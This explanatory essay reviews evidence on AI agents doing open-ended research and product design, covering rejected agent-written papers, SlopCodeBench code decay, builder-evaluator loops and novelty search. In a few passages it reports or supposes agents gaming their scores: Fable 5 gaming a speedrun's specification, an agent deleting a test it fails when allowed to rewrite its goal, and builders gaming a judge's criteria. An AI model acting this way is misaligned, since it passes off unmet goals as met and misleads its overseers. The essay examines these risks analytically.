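An agent without a fixed score to beat also has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions from two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for NeurIPS, a top machine-learning conference.

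Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credit, full web access and five days, which the researchers extended to six. The agents could also get reviews of their drafts from a separate AI reviewer and three outside AI reviewing tools. People also stepped in to fix a bug in the harness and ask for more readable writing, but gave no hints about either question.

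The agents did all the engineering. They debugged GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. In a survey before the experiment, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly justified and the writing hard to follow. In one paper, the agent tested a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no working signal existed.

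The authors said their own early approaches resembled the agents' first ideas, so those ideas were not the main problem. But the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

More feedback didn't fix this. In about fifteen rounds, the separate AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. But since the authors rejected both papers, it's unclear whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

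Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. The harness might also have caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues partly addressed this concern by repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where nearly all of the same failures appeared.

### Why some scores are easier to beat

Agents sometimes make progress when the task is to train a model. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting method needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between them. A general weakness at machine-learning experiments therefore can't fully explain why the same model gained nothing in Epoch AI's test.

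Three features of the scores might help to explain the difference.

| Goal | One trial | Noise | What a near miss reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 matrix procedure | Searches from random starts | None in the final check | How often the search reaches its best number |
| Jacobian counterexample | A brief calculation | None | Very little |
| Fewer training steps | A training run | Some | The number of steps saved |
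| New post-training method | A training run | Enough to fake a gain | A small gain that may be luck |

The time each test takes limits how many ideas an agent can try. When Anthropic had agents work on training a stronger model with help from a weaker one, it chose models small enough that each training run took less than two hours.

Noise makes this limit much tighter. Suppose an agent has 3,000 GPU-hours, each training run takes 50, and the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. Its new method is truly 1 point better than the old one. If it runs each method once, the better method will look worse 36% of the time. Running each method 30 times reduces that chance to about 3%, but uses the whole budget on one idea. Without noise, the agent could test the old method once and then try 59 new ones.

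Noise also makes it possible to get a better score by running a method many times and keeping only the best result. With the same numbers, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score on average about 3 points above the old method's true average, which is three times the gain from the method that works. An exact check doesn't have this weakness, because a false proof fails it however many attempts are made. It therefore makes sense to keep the one success from many attempts at a mathematical problem, but not to keep the best of many noisy training runs and ignore the rest.

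Low noise doesn't prevent every kind of gaming, though. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes another contest with a well-defined score, in which agents had to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable 5 set a record and also gamed the specification.

Loops that improve their work in small steps depend most on what they can learn from a near miss. Because there is no score between 49 and 48, AlphaEvolve's developers also scored how reliably each program searched. They report that using several scores often improves the result even when only one matters, perhaps because it preserves a wider variety of programs. But the Jacobian counterexample and the unit distance proof came from problems where a near miss reveals very little. A loop needs informative scores less if the model can reach the answer by reasoning.

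SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), addresses this lack of information. Standard training gives a model a single number for each attempt, which doesn't show which part went wrong. SDPO also uses text such as error messages, which can explain the failure. This supports the idea that richer feedback helps, but for training a model rather than guiding an agent's research.

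The tasks also differ in how much novelty they require. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. An agent can save hundreds of training steps by choosing and adjusting known techniques, but Epoch AI asked for a new technique.

Researchers have tested only some of these explanations. Epoch AI's experiment with the SDPO paper suggests that agents struggle to carry out a good idea even when someone supplies it. The repeat by Kirgis and colleagues makes it unlikely that one particular model or harness caused the failures they saw. Some evidence also suggests that more trials help, since Fable 5 had closed 41% of Prime Intellect's gap after one day and 82% after nearly nine. But none of these studies varied the resources each trial used, the noise or the detail of the feedback while keeping the task the same.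 Epoch AI could test the effect of noise by giving agents the average of 30 runs for every method they try, without counting the extra runs against their budget. If the agents still abandoned SDPO, noise would not be the main reason.

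## When the product has to be invented

Epoch AI's agents failed to invent a good training method, but they at least had a specific number to raise. People who want a new kind of product often can't give an agent a number, or even a full description, because they find out what they need by seeing failed attempts.

### Why the specification comes late

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems of this kind "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as solving an equation, where people can state the whole task in advance and recognize a right answer. They were writing about social policy. Somebody who sets out to reduce poverty has to decide whether it comes from low wages, bad schools or poor health, and each diagnosis points to a remedy. A planner can't gather all the relevant facts before looking for a solution, because the solution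 the planner has in mind determines which facts are relevant.

Rittel and Webber also wrote that answers to wicked problems are better or worse, not true or false, and that nothing in the problem shows when to stop. Planners stop because they run out of time, money or patience, but an agent loop needs a goal and a stop condition before it starts.

Mistakes in software are easier to undo than mistakes in social policy. Rittel and Webber pointed out that nobody can build a freeway just to see whether it works. A developer can add a comment section and delete it after a week, so failed attempts are a practical way to find out what the problem is.

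In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) studied how experienced designers do this by recording nine industrial designers as they worked on the same task, a system for collecting litter on Dutch trains. A designer would get an idea for part of a solution from a fact in the brief. That idea changed how the designer saw the problem, which led to other solutions. Several designers, for example, began to treat newspapers separately from the rest of the litter. This back-and-forth is called co-evolution. Dorst and Cross added a distinction between the "default" version of a problem and the "surprise" that leads a designer away from it.

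Nine designers are a small sample, but a study of a design team, *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* (2013), also found regular episodes of co-evolution. The team leader often started them, and they tended to occur when people were expressing uncertainty. A later review, *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, found that researchers had used the word for several distinct ideas and that the concept had largely escaped criticism. For agent loops, the relevant observation is only that designers change the problem while they work on it.

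### A comment section with the wrong goal

Suppose the editor of a local newspaper wants fewer arguments under its articles and asks for the feature from the earlier example, a ten-minute wait before replying. A loop builds it overnight, and every test passes.

Two weeks later there are as many arguments as before. The editor reads fifty of them and finds that most began when a reader pointed out a mistake in an article and other readers defended the reporter. The readers who pointed out mistakes wanted a correction. A better product would drop the ten-minute wait, give readers a button for reporting a suspected mistake, and show the reporter's answer beside the paragraph.

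Running the original loop more times would only have made the wait more reliable. An agent could have read the same fifty arguments and had the same idea, but a version without the wait would have failed the tests, and a strict harness would have discarded it. The editor changed the purpose of the product, so the specification and the tests had to change too.

If the harness lets the agent rewrite its own goal, the agent can also remove a test it is failing. The harness can't distinguish this from a real improvement to the goal, because in both cases the agent replaces a check it failed with one it passes. Locking the tests prevents this cheating, but it also prevents the agent from discovering that the tests are about the wrong thing. Someone outside the loop therefore has to judge whether a new goal is better or only easier.

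### Requirements that arrive in stages

In less extreme cases, the purpose stays the same but the requirements keep growing. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with this. It has 36 programming problems, each split into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier session. It doesn't know what later checkpoints will require.

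In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool handles only Python files and simple text patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that has written assumptions about Python into every function will have to rewrite most of those functions at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth, while one that has kept each language in a separate part can add another part.

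The specifications describe only what a user would observe, so the agent chooses the program's structure. It sees a few examples but none of the tests. Orlanski and colleagues score the result in three ways. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has a table of newer results.

| Score | What the program must pass | Best in the paper | Best in the newer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | All tests for this checkpoint and earlier ones | 14.8% (GPT-5.5) | 16.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
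| Isolated | All tests for this checkpoint | 28.1% (GPT-5.5) | 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Core | Tests of the main behavior in the specification | 67.3% (Opus 4.6) | 74.0% (Opus 5.5) |

The strict score rose by three checkpoints, from 29 of the 196 to 32. The newer table doesn't yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. In the paper, no agent got through every checkpoint of any problem.

Early mistakes greatly reduce the strict score. Suppose a problem has five checkpoints, an agent has a 32% chance of meeting each set of new requirements, and it never repairs an old mistake. It will complete the whole problem about once in 300 attempts, and its average strict score will be 9%. Real agents do somewhat better, probably because their successes are concentrated in the easier problems. Most of their programs do the main things the specification asks for and fail on less obvious cases, so a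 low strict score doesn't mean the programs are useless.

### Does the code decay?

Orlanski and colleagues also measured two ways in which code gets worse. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. They give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(number of lines)

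Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, and each simple branch adds one. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

For example, ten functions with 25 lines and a complexity of 5 each have a mass of 25, or 250 in total, and erosion is zero. If an agent then adds every new feature to one of them until it has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, that function's mass rises to 200, the total to 425, and erosion to 47%. In one real run, Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function handled seven options in the same way but had separate code for each.

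Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 public Python projects. The comparison is rough because those projects weren't written to solve the same 36 problems.

It is also unclear how much harm the decay does. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion barely correlated with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02), and only weakly with the cost of that checkpoint (0.17). Program length predicted both better. Erosion may take more than eight rounds to cause trouble, but the benchmark doesn't show that.

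Prompts changed how the code looked more than how well it worked. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut the erosion in GPT-5.5's code from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the public projects, but the model's strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With the same prompt, two other models' strict scores stayed the same or fell slightly. In most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. An agent rewarded for low erosion could split long functions at arbitrary points, which would lower the erosion score without making the program easier to extend.

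SlopCodeBench tests one part of design, which is choosing a structure that can accommodate requirements nobody has mentioned yet. Agents do poorly at this by its strict standard, though nobody knows how people would score. It doesn't test whether agents can choose the requirements, because people wrote all of them and took several from existing tools. For example, the code-search problem follows a program called ast-grep. In the newspaper's case, a benchmark like this could test whether an agent can replace a ten-minute wait with a correction button when the editor asks for one, but not whether it would have thought of the button itself.

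### Putting originality into the check

A developer who wants originality can have a judge grade it. Prithvi Rajasekaran tried this in Anthropic's experiments of March 2026, in which one agent built web pages and another evaluated them. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, tried it out and graded it on four criteria: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. To do well on originality, a page had to show deliberate creative choices. Unmodified standard components and purple gradients over white cards failed. Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two.

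The builder went through 5 to 15 rounds per page, and a full run could take four hours. After each round it could refine its design or start a different one. In the best example, Rajasekaran asked for the website of a Dutch art museum. After nine rounds the builder had made a polished dark page, much as he had expected. In the tenth it discarded the page and built a room in perspective, with a checkered floor, paintings on the walls and doorways to other galleries. He had not seen a leap like this when a page was generated in a single attempt.

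Museums had put walk-through galleries online long before, so the room was new only within that run. It still shows that a loop can abandon a good conventional design for a different one, which a loop that compares each page with a reference would never do. But it is a single example that the experimenter picked out, and he reports no ratings by outside judges.

Some of his other observations suggest that the grading improved the pages less than it seems. The first round's pages, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, were already better than those Claude made without the criteria. He had shown the criteria to the builder too, so they also worked as an ordinary prompt. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria pushed the pages towards one look. He often preferred a page from the middle of a run to the last one, although the evaluator's scores generally rose.

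A builder could game such a grade by avoiding every cliché on the list and choosing the next most common style. It could also make a page unusual at the expense of usability. Suppose the judge gives marks out of 10, and design quality and originality count three times as much as craft and functionality. A striking page with marks of 8, 9, 6 and 3 on those criteria averages 7.5, so it beats a plain page with 6, 5, 8 and 9, which averages 6.25, even though visitors can't use the striking one. When Rajasekaran moved on from single pages to whole applications, he set a minimum for every criterion, which rules out the second trick.

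Those applications were a 2D game maker and the music production program with the silent record button. For the game maker, a planning agent expanded one sentence into 16 features. A single agent had produced a game in which the characters ignored the keyboard, whereas the full harness produced one that Rajasekaran could play until he reached a wall too high to jump. The harness cost more than 20 times as much, $200 instead of $9 according to Nextpoint's *Article Review*. The later run that built the music program took about four hours and cost $124. The extra money bought a more complete product, but game makers and music programs are familiar kinds of software, and the planner added AI features because Rajasekaran had told it to look for places to put them.

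### Ideas that were better on paper

Two human studies give reason for caution about whether a judge can recognize a good new idea before anyone has tried it. In the first, experts in language processing rated research ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as more novel than ideas from other experts. In the second, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, 24 from the agent and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from graded the results out of 10.

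| Average score | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. The AI ideas also ended up with slightly lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be chance. The scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases. A loop that picked ideas by their rated novelty would have chosen the AI ideas, and its choice would have had little to do with which projects worked out.

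The result is weak evidence about current models, which can run many such experiments themselves. But untested ideas are still hard to judge, since the judges who got it wrong were human experts. In the 2026 study in which agents took on two unpublished research questions, the best mark either paper received was for originality. Kirgis and colleagues report that the paper on personas got 3 out of 4 for originality and 2 out of 6 overall. The agent had made new datasets and some new methods, but drew conclusions the evidence didn't support.

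### Rewarding difference

Another approach doesn't ask whether a candidate is good at all. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, proposed novelty search, in which a program keeps the candidates that behave least like earlier ones. A candidate's score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors, where the neighbors come from the current candidates and an archive of past ones:

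novelty(x) = [d(x, y₁) + d(x, y₂) + … + d(x, yₖ)] / k

One experiment tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes. An ordinary score, which rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit, led them into dead ends beside it. Novelty search instead rewarded new behavior, defined as the place where a robot ended up, so the robots eventually had to leave the dead ends. In the harder maze, the ordinary score produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs and novelty search in 39.

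The maze's walls limited how many new places the robots could reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could score as novel by wandering into empty space, and novelty search lost its advantage. Software has no such limit. A comment section that sorts replies by the number of vowels is very different from all earlier ones, and one that rearranges itself at random would count as new every time. AlphaEvolve avoids this problem by keeping the best program of each type, but that requires a score as well as a measure of difference. Somebody also has to choose which differences count. If the measure for the newspaper's comment section covers only layout, a novelty search will produce many layouts but won't find the correction button.

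An easier method is to ask the model for something different. This can change the wording of the answers without changing the ideas, so variety has to be measured by something other than the text. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, sorted ideas by the kind of reasoning behind them. They took 11,683 published papers, found a few earlier papers that had probably inspired each one, and asked nine models for a new idea based on the same earlier papers. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Judged one at a time, the best model's ideas were about as specific as the human ones, and their narrow range was visible only across the whole collection.

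Connecting existing lines of work is recombination, so this fits the pattern in software. But the prompt may have encouraged recombination, because Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across the papers they were given. The human ideas had also passed peer review, and reviewers may reject many proposals that merely join two methods. The true difference could therefore be smaller than these figures.

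Some evidence suggests that asking for variety helps when the results are then ranked by score. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models propose ways to improve the training of small language models and ran the experiments automatically. At first, half of the prompts asked for combinations of earlier successes, and half showed earlier ideas and asked for completely different ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy on a mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. On a second task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1. The search did better than sampling more ideas, but it also showed the model its earlier results, so the requests for new ideas may not explain the improvement.

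Training a model on the same score instead made its ideas less varied. The average idea got better but the best one didn't, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. Suppose a simple idea always gains 1 point, while a bold one gains 5 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The simple idea gains more on average, 1 point against 0.5, so training favors it. But for invention the best result matters more than the average, and someone who tries 50 bold ideas and keeps the best will almost certainly gain 5 points.

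### Leaving the verdict to users

Users can recognize a useful product without a reference or a list of criteria. Agents can simulate users, as in LibraryDesignBench, which Snorkel AI describes as a test of how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. The best score is 48.9%, by Opus 5.5. This kind of check is fast and could run inside a loop. It may also favor conventional designs, because an agent will find a library easier to use if it resembles a famous one the agent has read about.

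Simulated users miss things too. Anthropic's evaluator clicked through the game maker and reported specific bugs, but the finished program gave users no indication that they should create characters before filling a level. Rajasekaran had to work that out by trial and error. Claude also can't hear, so it couldn't judge the music when it evaluated the music program.

Real users provide better evidence, but it takes longer to collect. Suppose 4% of the newspaper's comment threads turn into arguments, and a new design would cut that to 3%. The editor needs about 5,300 threads with each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. At 500 threads a day, each test takes three weeks, so she can test about 17 ideas a year.

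The measure can also mislead. If the new design makes commenting so tedious that most readers give up, the number of arguments will fall sharply. The editor would also have to count satisfied readers and decide how to weigh them against arguments.

Huntley will count CURSED as a success if it appears in the annual Stack Overflow survey of developers as either the "most loved" or the "most hated" language. Because real users decide the result, no agent could game it by editing a test file. But the survey wouldn't show which feature to change, and the criterion treats opposite reactions as equally good, which makes it less suitable for a product than for a joke.

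### What is left for people to do

In the same post, Huntley describes the feeling of being able to create anything, but then claims only that more loops can solve any problem in CURSED if "skilled operators" run them, meaning people with compiler experience who shape the work through prompts and don't leave Claude unattended. Yet he had never written a compiler before. Either the experience is less necessary than he thinks, or his lack of it helps explain why, by his own account, there is still a lot to fix.

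His claim is plausible for a compiler, where an expert can see that something is wrong and say what would be right. It is harder to apply to the comment section, because the editor could have run the loop with great skill and still got a ten-minute wait. She needed a reason to doubt her own specification, and she got it from reading the arguments. If "skill" includes finding such a reason, the claim also covers new products, but then the operator is inventing the product.

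Lattner similarly argues, based on his review of the C compiler, that design and the long-term care of software become more important as agents automate implementation. His claim agrees with most of the evidence about early 2026. As a forecast, though, it depends on agents not learning to design as they learned to implement, and a review of one compiler can't establish that they won't.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the pair of rejected papers, from a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. METR has since reported that it asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable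 Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. This matters for loops because an agent that can't design a good evaluation can't supply the check for its own invention. The usual explanation for the gap is that developers train models by reinforcement on tasks that a computer can score, and a computer can't score the choice of a research direction in the same way.

Both results support a gap, but each was measured at only one point in time, so neither can show whether the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, which could settle that question. SlopCodeBench also complicates the division between verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Its tasks are verifiable, since a computer scores every checkpoint, yet the best strict score has hardly moved. The agents never see the scoring tests while they work. A loop's success may depend less on whether a task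 can be verified in principle than on whether the agent gets the result in time to use it.

The dispute also leaves open how much of the human part an agent could take over if asked. The editor spent an hour reading and changed her mind. If she had given an agent the same fifty arguments and asked why they started, it might well have suggested the correction button. None of these experiments tested that. They gave agents a goal and measured how well they pursued it, or asked for new ideas and measured how good they were, but none let an agent present evidence that the goal was wrong.
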